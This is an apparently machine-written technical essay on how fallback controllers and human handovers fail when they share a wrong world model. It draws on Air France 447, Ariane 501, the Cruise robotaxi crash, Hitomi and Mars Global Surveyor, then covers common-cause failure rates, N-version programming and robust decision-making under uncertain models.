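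At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. At Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers this warning, equivalent to a margin of roughly 40 knots. The younger copilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up further. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and then started to fall.

By this time the probes were working again. The left-hand display had shown a false speed for only 29 seconds, and about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed speeds agreed, at 185 knots. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was at 35,000 feet, roughly the same altitude as when he had left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

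The investigators also simulated the first 50 seconds or so without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed very little, so it needed small corrections in roll and almost none in pitch. In this respect the fallback law worked well, and the two pilots had more time than they may have realised.

### Why the stall warning stopped

The stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold. This threshold is lower at high Mach numbers, so it depends on the airspeed readings. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second. According to the BEA, it should have continued for several seconds. All three Mach readings had probably become far too low, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack. One of the pilots asked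 what the warning was.

The later interruption had a different cause. The sensors on the fuselage that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to be reliable, so if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angles as invalid and the stall warning can't sound. This rule prevents spurious warnings, and it's sensible if a low reading really means there is little airflow.

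In a deep stall, this assumption is false. The last recorded values were a descent rate of 10,912 feet a minute, about 108 knots straight down, and a ground speed of 107 knots. Ignoring wind, the aircraft was moving through the air at about 150 knots on a path 45 degrees below the horizon. Its nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon, so the air met the wing at about 61 degrees. The pitot probes point forward and can't measure speed properly when the air comes from so far below. During the fall, the measured speed repeatedly fell below 60 knots, although there was plenty of airflow.

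The stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, while the aircraft was still completely stalled. When the younger copilot correctly pushed the stick forward to lower the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he then pulled back, which was the wrong action, and the warning stopped.

This feedback didn't cause the stall, but it probably made the situation harder to understand, especially for the captain, who hadn't seen how it began. The investigators thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when he returned. They suggested that a stall warning that always stays active might be better in such conditions, although designers would then need another way to prevent spurious warnings.

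### What the pilots had to work out

The pilots got no notice before they had to take over, whereas a driver in an automated car may get ten seconds. The BEA considers the pilots' surprise normal for any crew. Little changes for hours in cruise, and the younger copilot was already worried about the storms ahead. He then had to hand-fly a large aircraft at night, at high altitude and under an unfamiliar control law.

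The check that triggered alternate law was designed to detect blocked pitot probes, so the computers had a diagnosis, which an alarm often lacks. Yet the pilots got no message that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The ECAM, a display that lists faults and the actions to take, showed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of law. New messages kept replacing old ones, and none named the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

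The pilots could tell that they were in alternate law, and one of them announced it within seconds, but its consequences were less clear. The ECAM displayed a message that protections were lost, although load-factor protection remained. Only a small red flag beside the speed scale explicitly showed which version of alternate law was active. A pilot who had learned that an Airbus can't stall needed to realise immediately that this no longer applied. The ECAM also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

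The pilots also had other signals to deal with. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The flight directors, green bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared when the airspeed readings became invalid and came back automatically whenever two sources agreed. Once, they came back indicating a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate of climb. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they came back indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The younger copilot may have followed them and doubted the stall warning.

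Alternate law also removed a physical clue. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot holding altitude while slowing down has to pull harder and harder on the controls. Under a load-factor rule, the computers make that adjustment, so with too little thrust the A330 can slow down until it stalls while the stick stays in the middle. On flight 447, the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute without the pilots turning a trim wheel. Direct law would have given them more work but possibly a better sense of what was happening. An intermediate fallback mode can therefore be harder to understand than a lower one, especially if, like alternate 2, it treats pitch and roll differently.

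The copilots also had trouble monitoring each other. Movements of one sidestick are hard to see from the other seat, particularly in the dark. The older copilot told his colleague to descend but gave him no pitch angle or altitude to aim for, then returned to the messages. Neither copilot said that the aircraft was stalling.

### A procedure that crews rarely used

The pilots already had a fallback for unreliable airspeed. At a suitable nose angle and thrust setting, an aircraft settles at a safe speed without anyone having to measure it. Airbus had pilots memorise a few settings for emergencies and look up more precise ones in a table afterwards. The procedure also required them to switch off the flight directors. Like a baseline controller, the procedure depends on less data than normal flying does, but a person carries it out instead of a computer.

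To use the procedure, the crew had to recognise when it applied. Air France told its pilots to perform the memorised actions if false airspeed readings dangerously affected the flight. The BEA explains that pilots tended to associate this danger with a risk of hitting the ground, partly because they had practised the procedure at low altitude. A crew at 35,000 feet could reasonably conclude that it didn't apply.

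All three pilots had trained for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so. In that exercise, the three airspeed readings were wrong by similar amounts, so the computers raised no alarm and the pilots had to notice that the speed didn't match the pitch and thrust. On flight 447, by contrast, the pilots got many messages at once. Air France pilots also said the exercise surprised them little or not at all, because they expected it.

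Their stall training had similar gaps. The copilots had practised approaching a stall at about 10,000 feet, after an instructor had prepared them for it. At that height, trainees see a clear loss of speed before the warning sounds, and they don't learn how small the margin is in cruise. The simulators couldn't reproduce a fully developed stall, because their data covered only the range in which test pilots had flown the aircraft. Airbus's training manual stated that the protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. That reasoning applied to normal law, but the pilots would need the training only after the aircraft had dropped out of normal law.

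Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that pitot probes could ice up. They had exchanged information about earlier incidents and arranged to replace some probes. They considered the remaining risk acceptable partly because a procedure existed and the aircraft in the known incidents hadn't strayed far from their flight paths. The investigators concluded that this reasoning prevented anyone from examining why crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. A safety case that relies on a person as the last means of recovery needs evidence that people perform the recovery, and the available evidence here suggested that they didn't.

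### Design, training or crew

To assess whether another crew would have behaved in the same way, the BEA compared reports from seventeen similar events. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with what they saw. The confusion on flight 447 was therefore fairly typical, which is strong evidence that the handover was badly designed and that training didn't make up for it.

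But the other aircraft survived, so this doesn't explain the whole accident. The investigators could understand the copilot's first abrupt pull, given his surprise and the false loss of altitude. They found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have been following the flight directors, trying to climb out of the cloud or reacting to the buffeting, which he perhaps took for a sign of excessive speed. Their list of causes starts with the false airspeeds, but most of the later items describe what the crew did or failed to recognise.

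The two views are compatible. The earlier crews apparently avoided disaster largely because they didn't disturb the aircraft much. If a fallback works only while the pilots do little, it will eventually fail with a crew that does more. The copilot's inputs made this flight different from the earlier ones, but the design and the training made it likely that he would have to act without understanding the problem.

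The French courts disagreed about which of these mattered legally. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The court found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). The prosecutors had asked for this acquittal but changed their position for the appeal. They argued that Airbus had underestimated the probe failures and informed crews poorly, and that Air France had trained its pilots too little to handle them. They requested convictions on 26 November 2025, according to *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026).

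The Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that they were "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted, and that the companies could have avoided the crash if they had grasped how serious the failure was. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. Airbus had blamed the crew's erratic behaviour and poor decisions.

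Both companies said they would appeal the judgment, Airbus to France's highest court, according to the Associated Press in *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). The main French pilots' union welcomed the verdict, saying it would be unacceptable to blame the pilots alone. The word "solely" makes more sense as a statement about blame than about physical causes, because the simulation shows that the aircraft would have kept its altitude without the pilot's inputs. If the companies failed to prepare the pilots for a foreseeable emergency, a court can hold them responsible for the mistakes that followed.

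Technical changes began long before the court proceedings ended. In 2009, regulators required airlines to replace most of the probes of the type that had iced up on flight 447. Manufacturers revised stall procedures so that pilots first lower the nose and only then consider thrust. Since May 2016, European airlines have had to train pilots to prevent and recover from a loss of control, including stalls. In December 2019, this training also became mandatory in courses for initial pilot licences and type ratings. The new probes reduce how often the computers hand control to the pilots, and the training should make the remaining handovers safer. Neither gives pilots clearer information about what the computers have rejected, so designers would have to address that separately.

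### Two other accidents and a recall

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed off the French coast during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. The crew had slowed the aircraft in an improvised demonstration of the protection that limits the angle of attack, expecting the computers to intervene. But water had entered the angle-of-attack sensors during maintenance and frozen. Two of the three sensors were stuck at similar angles, so their matching errors outvoted the one correct reading. The computers on flight 447 detected the bad data and withdrew the protection, whereas those on the XL Airways flight accepted bad data, so the crew continued to rely on a protection that couldn't work. Such a common-cause failure is more dangerous in one respect, because the computers can stay in normal law and report no fault.

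AirAsia flight 8501 crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement had set off repeated warnings. The crew apparently tried to clear them by cutting the power to two computers. This disconnected the autopilot and put the A320 into alternate law. When the aircraft rolled sharply to the left, the copilot pulled back on the stick. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell, much like flight 447, even though its airspeed sensors were working. A sudden change of law and an unexpected roll were enough to start the sequence, which suggests that better probes alone can't solve the handover problem.

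In late November 2025, Airbus recalled about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, a few weeks after a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Airbus suspected that intense solar radiation had corrupted data in a flight-control computer. The autopilot stayed on, so a fault inside the computers can move the aircraft without first causing a handover to the pilots. For most of the aircraft, the fix was to go back to an earlier version of the software, which engineers could reinstall on the ground.

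## When the fallback depends on the same wrong model

After an invalidation alarm, a Simplex system replaces the controller but often keeps the world model. Engineers compute the recoverable region from this model, the decision module uses it to predict the next interval, and the safety proof of the baseline controller usually assumes it. Simplex was designed to handle misbehaving software in the advanced controller, and sharing a model does no harm in that case because the model is still correct. If the model itself is wrong, the region, the prediction and the proof can all be wrong together, so switching to the baseline controller may not keep the system safe.

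### A crash in which every module works

The car from the earlier sections approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s. In its world model, the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², so the decision module lets the advanced controller continue until the gap is 36.4 metres. Suppose the road is so slippery that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s².

With the true figure, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 20.3²/6, or about 68.7 metres, after one more interval of full acceleration. The car covers 2 metres in that interval, so it should have switched to braking about 70.7 metres from the obstacle. Instead it switches at 36.4 metres, brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 36.4), or 13.5 m/s (49 km/h). If the check at 36.4 metres just passes and the advanced controller accelerates for one more interval, the car hits the obstacle at 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

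An engineer who examined the modules afterwards would find that each one met its specification. The decision module applied its test correctly and on time, the baseline controller commanded full braking, and the proof contains no mistake. But every specification relied on the figure of 6 m/s².

The alarm also comes too late. A monitor can compare predicted with actual braking only while the car brakes, so if the car hasn't braked hard recently, the first evidence appears after the baseline controller has taken over. By then, the switch that the alarm would trigger has already happened. The evidence is clear, because the barrier certificate from the section on Simplex, B = v²/12 − d, should never increase under the baseline controller. On this road it starts at −3.1, rises by nearly 10 per second and passes zero after about 0.3 seconds. But half a second after the switch, the car needs 57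 metres to stop and has 26.8 left.

### What the two controllers can share

A primary controller and its fallback may have more in common than braking strength. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) argue that the safety value of a Simplex-style fallback depends on what the monitor covers, how fast the switch is, what the fallback can do and how independent the parts are. They call for a common-cause analysis of sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and tools, and warn that dividing software into modules does not make the modules independent.

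For the car, engineers could look for shared dependencies with the following tests.

| Shared dependency | How one error defeats both controllers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Both rely on braking of 6 m/s² | Simulate weaker brakes without telling the decision module, and find where crashes begin |
| State estimate | Both take the speed from wheels that may be sliding | Feed in a speed that is too low and see whether the fallback still stops in time |
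| Surroundings | Both use the same list of detected objects | Delete a pedestrian from the list in a simulation and see whether the fallback avoids her |
| Actuators | Both send commands to the same brakes | Disable part of the braking system on a test track, then trigger the fallback |
| Timing | Both run on the same processor | Overload the processor and measure the delay before braking starts |
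| Monitor | The monitor uses the sensors or the model that it is supposed to check | Introduce a known error and see whether the alarm comes while the fallback can still succeed |

In the test of dynamics, the car would start to crash as soon as the true braking fell below about 5.5 m/s², even if the advanced controller held its speed constant. Engineers would learn that the design has almost no margin for this error. But they can introduce only errors they have thought of, and before the accidents described below, nobody had tried the critical combination.

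### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and motion. One was active and the other was on standby, so the main computer could switch to it if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software.

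The software came from Ariane 4 and included a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and after about 37 seconds the value became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. With no working unit left, the main computer treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket veered so sharply that the air tore it apart.

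Engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal value, because they believed physical limits or a large margin would keep those three in range. The horizontal value did stay in range on Ariane 4's flight path, but the project partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's flight path in the requirements for the units. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check the unprotected variables.

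The specification also required a unit to shut down after any software exception. The Board attributes this rule to a habit of considering only random hardware failures. If a component in one unit wears out, the other unit is probably healthy, so shutting down the faulty one makes sense. But a design error affects both units under the same conditions, and here the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

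The Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. That would have saved this flight, because the value that overflowed didn't matter. But the rule isn't safe for every system. In the Birgenair crash, for example, the autopilot acted on a false airspeed. The Board also made a more widely applicable recommendation, that reviewers should identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives. The European Space Agency also planned to review how the rocket handles double failures, according to its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*.

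A ground test with simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's flight path would have revealed the problem. Engineers had planned to include the real units in their simulations of the whole system, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The models didn't contain the error, so the simulations couldn't reveal it.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, drawing on the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started a minimal-risk manoeuvre, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

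The taxi's software chose how to stop after a collision by estimating how severe it was, according to a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The estimate depended partly on the type of object and which side of the vehicle it had hit. Pulling over was meant to take the taxi out of active traffic, which would be sensible after a light scrape along the side. The software registered a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi drove on instead of making an emergency stop because it misjudged where the pedestrian was, which part of the vehicle had hit her and where the vehicle itself was.

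The taxi therefore used a false picture of its surroundings both to choose its fallback and to carry it out. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the accident. As in the braking example, the parts worked as designed, but the design couldn't represent a person under the vehicle. Koopman notes that a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

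He argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, because its recent data suggested that it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. The staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. Waiting for permission can block traffic, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped at junctions during the San Francisco power cut. But collisions with pedestrians are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, so requests to remote staff are unlikely to queue up, and driving over a trapped person is far worse than blocking a lane for a minute.

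A much cruder check eventually stopped the taxi. The pedestrian's body resisted the motion, so one front wheel spun. The software registered the wheel slip as a fault, entered a degraded state and slowed the taxi to a stop. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check couldn't recognise a person, but it didn't depend on the object tracking that had failed.

### Two spacecraft in safe mode

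A spacecraft's equivalent of pulling over is safe mode, in which it suspends its work, secures its power supply and waits for instructions from Earth. Errors in safe mode can stay hidden for a long time because the spacecraft rarely uses it.

Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after its launch. Its gyroscopes measured rotation with a small constant error, or bias, which the control software estimated using a star tracker, a camera that determines orientation from the stars. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the estimate could temporarily become too large after a manoeuvre, until data from the star tracker corrected it. That morning, the star tracker stopped supplying data almost immediately, so the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore registered a rotation that wasn't happening. It tried to stop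 this rotation with the reaction wheels, spinning masses used to turn the satellite, and this made the satellite start rotating.

The star tracker recovered about four minutes later and measured the orientation correctly. By then the software's estimate, drifting at 21.7 degrees per hour, was wrong by about 1.4 degrees. The software rejected any star data that differed from its estimate by more than 1 degree, so it kept rejecting the correct measurements. Hitomi's check for a wrong orientation used the Sun's direction as calculated by the control software, which contained the same error. Designers had not used the satellite's Sun sensor for this check because the sensor's field of view was narrower than the range of orientations needed for observations, and they feared needless switches to safe mode.

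About six hours later, the reaction wheels reached the limit of the rotation they could absorb, and the satellite entered its safe mode. This fallback was fairly independent of the original error, since it switched to spare gyroscopes and a spare computer and used the Sun sensor. However, it controlled the satellite with thrusters whose settings were wrong.

Operators had sent these settings on 28 February. The settings determined how long each thruster should fire to produce a given turning force, so every value had to be positive. The person who entered them didn't know that negative values from another program had to be converted, and nobody checked the result in the simulator. Before safe mode, the satellite was turning at about 22 degrees per hour. JAXA concludes that the thrusters then fired in an unexpected direction and made it spin faster and faster. Its solar panels would break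 off at around 150 degrees per second, nearly 25,000 times its earlier speed. The satellite broke up about half an hour after entering safe mode.

Hitomi's bias estimate and thruster settings were separate errors, so this wasn't strictly a common-cause failure. The wrong settings had no effect while the reaction wheels controlled the satellite, so the error stayed hidden for four weeks. A fallback can therefore fail because of its own untested model, even if it doesn't share the model that the alarm flagged.

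A single mistake caused both the emergency on Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, and part of the failure to recover from it. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the events back to September 2005, when operators updated the antenna's emergency pointing direction in two redundant control systems but entered it with slightly different precision in each. The difference was harmless, but when operators tried to make the two copies identical in June 2006, they wrote data to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the antenna's emergency pointing direction.

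Five months later, on 2 November 2006, a command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software classified the panel as stuck and put the spacecraft into safe mode, in an orientation that exposed one battery directly to the Sun. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery, and the other battery couldn't supply the whole spacecraft. According to NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the spacecraft probably had too little power to control its orientation within 11 hours. Controllers couldn't diagnose the problem because the antenna pointed away from Earth.

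Electronic Design points out that the safety response didn't check whether the new orientation would cause overheating. It treated the orientation as safe, although its safety depends on where the Sun is. The redundant control systems didn't help, because the mistake arose from an attempt to keep them identical.

### How dependence changes the failure rate

A calculation shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose a primary controller fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and its fallback fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have a double failure about once every 1,000 days.

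Now suppose that 10 per cent of the primary failures have a cause that also disables the fallback. Engineers often call this share β. With λ for the primary failure rate and q for the probability that the fallback fails for some other reason, the rate of double failures is

λ[β + (1 − β)q] = 10⁻⁴ × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001] ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour.

This rate is about 100 times the independent figure, and the fleet would have a double failure every ten days. Making the fallback ten times as reliable in other respects would reduce the rate by less than one per cent, while halving β would nearly halve it. To keep the rate below twice the independent figure, β can be at most about 0.1 per cent.

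The average also doesn't show how the fallback performs after an invalidation alarm. Suppose that out of 1,000 primary failures, 900 come from faults in the advanced controller's software and 100 from errors in the world model. The fallback fails after one of the software faults and all 100 model errors, so the common-cause share is about 10 per cent. Engineers who tested the fallback only with software faults would correctly find that it works after 99.9 per cent of them, but it would fail every time after an invalidation alarm.

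To show with 95 per cent confidence that β is below 1 per cent, engineers would need to observe about 300 independent primary failures with no double failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ primary failures per hour, that would take 3 million hours of operation, during which the software and the conditions would have to stay much the same. Showing that β is below 0.1 per cent would take 30 million hours. Most designers therefore have to rely on analysis and deliberate tests.

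### Independently written programs

One way to reduce the common-cause share is to have separate teams write the primary software and the backup, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

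Programmers at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more test cases. Six versions never failed, and most of the others failed less than once in 1,000 cases. But in 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed together. Knight and Leveson's statistical test implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In a few cases, eight versions failed at once. Several programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

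Eckhardt and Lee had published a theoretical explanation a year earlier. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is what independence would give. Suppose a tenth of all versions fail on any hard input, hard inputs make up 1 per cent of the total, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs, so independence would give a double failure once in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or once in 10,000.

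Avižienis and colleagues, who had developed N-version programming, objected that the development process and acceptance tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment were less rigorous than the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently and had not claimed that using several versions is useless. Their reply seems right. The experiment shows that separate authorship alone doesn't justify multiplying failure rates, though it doesn't show how strongly the failures of professionally developed flight software would be related.

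Two later replies are more encouraging. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that if teams use different methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that a majority vote among three programs can be tens of times as reliable as a single program, even with the dependence that Knight and Leveson observed.

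These results are too optimistic for a fallback that has to respond to a wrong world model, because the 27 programmers had a correct specification and only sometimes implemented it wrongly. Having different people write the fallback helps only if they also use different assumptions. If two teams receive a specification that assumes 6 m/s² of braking, both can implement it perfectly and both cars will still crash when only 3 m/s² is available.

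### Reducing the dependence

The most direct remedy is to prove the fallback safe under weaker assumptions than the primary controller, such as braking of only 3 m/s². The designer has to use the weaker assumption for the switching rule as well. A fallback that is safe at 3 m/s² still crashes if the decision module switches to it at 36.4 metres instead of 70.7.

In an invented example, the primary relies on braking of at least 6 m/s² and the fallback on at least 3 m/s². The brakes deliver less than 6 m/s² on one journey in 100 and less than 3 m/s² on one in 2,000, so when the primary's assumption is false, the fallback's is also false in 5 per cent of cases. That is much better than 100 per cent, but the assumptions are still far from independent, because ice makes both false. If the fallback relied on only 1 m/s², the car would have to switch to it about 208 metres from the obstacle. Each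 weaker assumption makes the car interrupt normal driving earlier, often unnecessarily.

A fallback can also use sensors that work on a different principle. JAXA says an independent Sun sensor with a wide field of view could have saved Hitomi. If the satellite had entered a safe mode as soon as the Sun was more than 30 degrees from its expected direction, it would have switched to the spare computer and reset the bias estimate. The reaction wheels could have stayed in control, so the faulty thruster settings wouldn't have mattered. At 22 degrees per hour, a satellite that starts out facing the Sun turns 30 degrees in under an hour and a half, well before Hitomi's wheels reached their limit.

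An additional sensor helps only if the system uses its readings. Hitomi's star tracker was correct, but the software was designed to use the other estimate, which was wrong, when the two disagreed. Multiple sensors may also fail under the same conditions. Fog can impair both a camera and a laser scanner, and three pitot probes iced up together on Air France 447. If one program processes the data from all the sensors, it can introduce the same error into each sensor's data.

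Some fallbacks rely on passive physics and need no computer. In a lorry's air brakes, compressed air holds back a powerful spring, and if the air escapes, the spring applies the parking brake. This works without sensors, software or electricity, so it avoids many of the dependencies that a computerised fallback would share with the main system. But the spring only stops the wheels from turning, and the lorry still needs grip to slow down, so on a slippery road it would stop no sooner than with its ordinary brakes.

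Engineers can check the fallback's assumptions while the primary controller is still working. A car could test whether its tyres grip by braking at 6 m/s² for 0.2 seconds when nobody is close behind, which would slow it by 1.2 m/s. If the tyres don't grip, the car can slow down and recalculate its switching distance before it meets an obstacle. Spacecraft operators can run the stored emergency settings in a simulator after every change. Such a test would probably have revealed Hitomi's negative values. NASA's review board found that Mars Global Surveyor's operators should have reviewed its control settings periodically.

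A successful check is evidence only about conditions at the time it was made. The car's test shows how good the grip was on that stretch of road, but there may be ice around the next bend. The check can also be wrong. When it correctly finds that the fallback won't work, the system needs another response, and a second fallback would also depend on assumptions.

### Why some assumption always remains

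Adding more fallbacks can't remove the need to assume something about the world beyond what the system has observed. A manoeuvre is guaranteed to be safe only if it avoids harm in every possible world that is consistent with those observations. Without a further assumption, every manoeuvre ends badly in at least one of those worlds, so none is guaranteed to be safe, including doing nothing. For example, brakes that have worked 1,000 times may fail the next time, and a lane that looks empty may contain something the sensors can't detect.

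The designer can't guarantee anything without assuming that some of these worlds are not the real one. Better monitoring can rule out worlds that conflict with the data, but not those that have behaved normally so far and will change in the next second. Even a parked car is safe only if its brake holds and other drivers avoid it.

Designers can still choose which assumption everything else will depend on. A good one is weaker than the assumptions it backs up, is supported by separate evidence, and is unlikely to fail for the same reason they do. For example, "the tyres can slow the car by at least 1 m/s²" is true on many more roads than "at least 6 m/s²". But a car relying on the weaker assumption has to begin braking about 208 metres from every obstacle it approaches at 20 m/s, even on a dry road where 36 metres would have been enough.

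## Acting safely under every model that still fits the data

A fixed fallback that assumes braking of only 1 m/s² must always allow 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s. After an invalidation alarm, the car could instead keep a range of candidate models, eliminate those that conflict with new measurements, and choose an action that is acceptable under all the remaining ones, which form the consistent set. As this set shrinks, the car can become less cautious without guessing which candidate is right.

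### Two ways to decide which models remain

If engineers know a limit on the measurement error, they can eliminate models by simple arithmetic. Suppose that after an alarm, the car treats every constant braking strength between 1 and 8 m/s² as possible. It brakes fully for half a second at a time and measures how much speed it loses, with an error of at most 0.25 m/s. If the measured loss is z, the braking strength must lie between (z − 0.25)/0.5 and (z + 0.25)/0.5.

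| Measured loss of speed | Braking that fits this measurement | Consistent set afterwards | Distance to allow from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 2.7 to 3.7 m/s² | 2.7 to 3.7 m/s² | 74 m |
| 1.45 m/s | 2.4 to 3.4 m/s² | 2.7 to 3.4 m/s² | 74 m |
| 0.9 m/s | 1.3 to 2.3 m/s² | Empty | None can be derived |

The first measurement reduces the stopping distance from 200 metres to 74. The second shrinks the set but not the distance, because it rules out only strong braking and the distance depends on the weakest braking that remains possible. The third measurement allows at most 2.3 m/s², while the first requires at least 2.7, so no value fits both. The data therefore rule out every model in which braking is constant and the error never exceeds 0.25 m/s.

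Control engineers call this method set-membership estimation. If θ stands for the unknown parameters, f(θ) for the predicted measurement and W for the permitted errors, the consistent set after measurement z_t is

Θ_t = Θ_{t−1} ∩ {θ : z_t − f(θ) ∈ W}.

If the first set contains the true θ and every error stays within W, every later set will contain it too. But a single error outside W can remove the true θ permanently.

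Many sensors have no strict limit on their errors, though larger errors are rarer. For these sensors, engineers can build the set by inverting a sequential test, such as the gambler's test from the first section. They run a separate test against each candidate model and drop the candidate when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. The set then always contains the true model with probability at least 1 − α, however many candidates there are, because only the test against the true model can drop it.

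*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a Bayesian version. Each candidate model has a prior probability, assigned before the data arrive, and a posterior probability that takes the data into account. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true model never falls below δ times its prior. A system can therefore keep every candidate whose posterior stays above this limit. The ratio of a candidate's prior to its posterior is the wealth of a gambler who bets against that candidate using the average prediction of all the candidates.

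Such a set can never become empty. The priors and the posteriors both add up to one, so at least one candidate always has a posterior no lower than its prior. If the errors were normally distributed, this method would use the three braking measurements to favour values around 2.6 m/s² and give no sign that the measurements conflict. To detect that all the candidates are wrong, a monitor needs a test that can reject them all, for instance by betting on outcomes that none of them predicts.

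Once the system has a consistent set of models C, it looks for an action whose harm is acceptable under every model in C. For the stopping distance, the weakest brakes are always the worst case, but in general the worst model depends on the action. If a lorry is following closely, for example, braking fully is most dangerous when the brakes are strong.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Often the probability of each outcome is unknown. In a Markov decision process, a system is in one of several states and a controller chooses an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a robust version, the designer specifies a set P(s,a) of possible probability distributions for the next state, given each state s and action a, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

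Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, compute this policy backwards from the last decision:

1. Assign a cost v_N(s) to ending in each state s.
2. For each state and action one step earlier, find the distribution p in P(s,a) that makes the expected future cost highest.
3. Add the immediate cost c(s,a), and choose the action with the lowest total:
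 v_t(s) = min_a [c(s,a) + max_{p ∈ P(s,a)} Σ p(s′) v_{t+1}(s′)].
4. Repeat for the step before, until the first decision.

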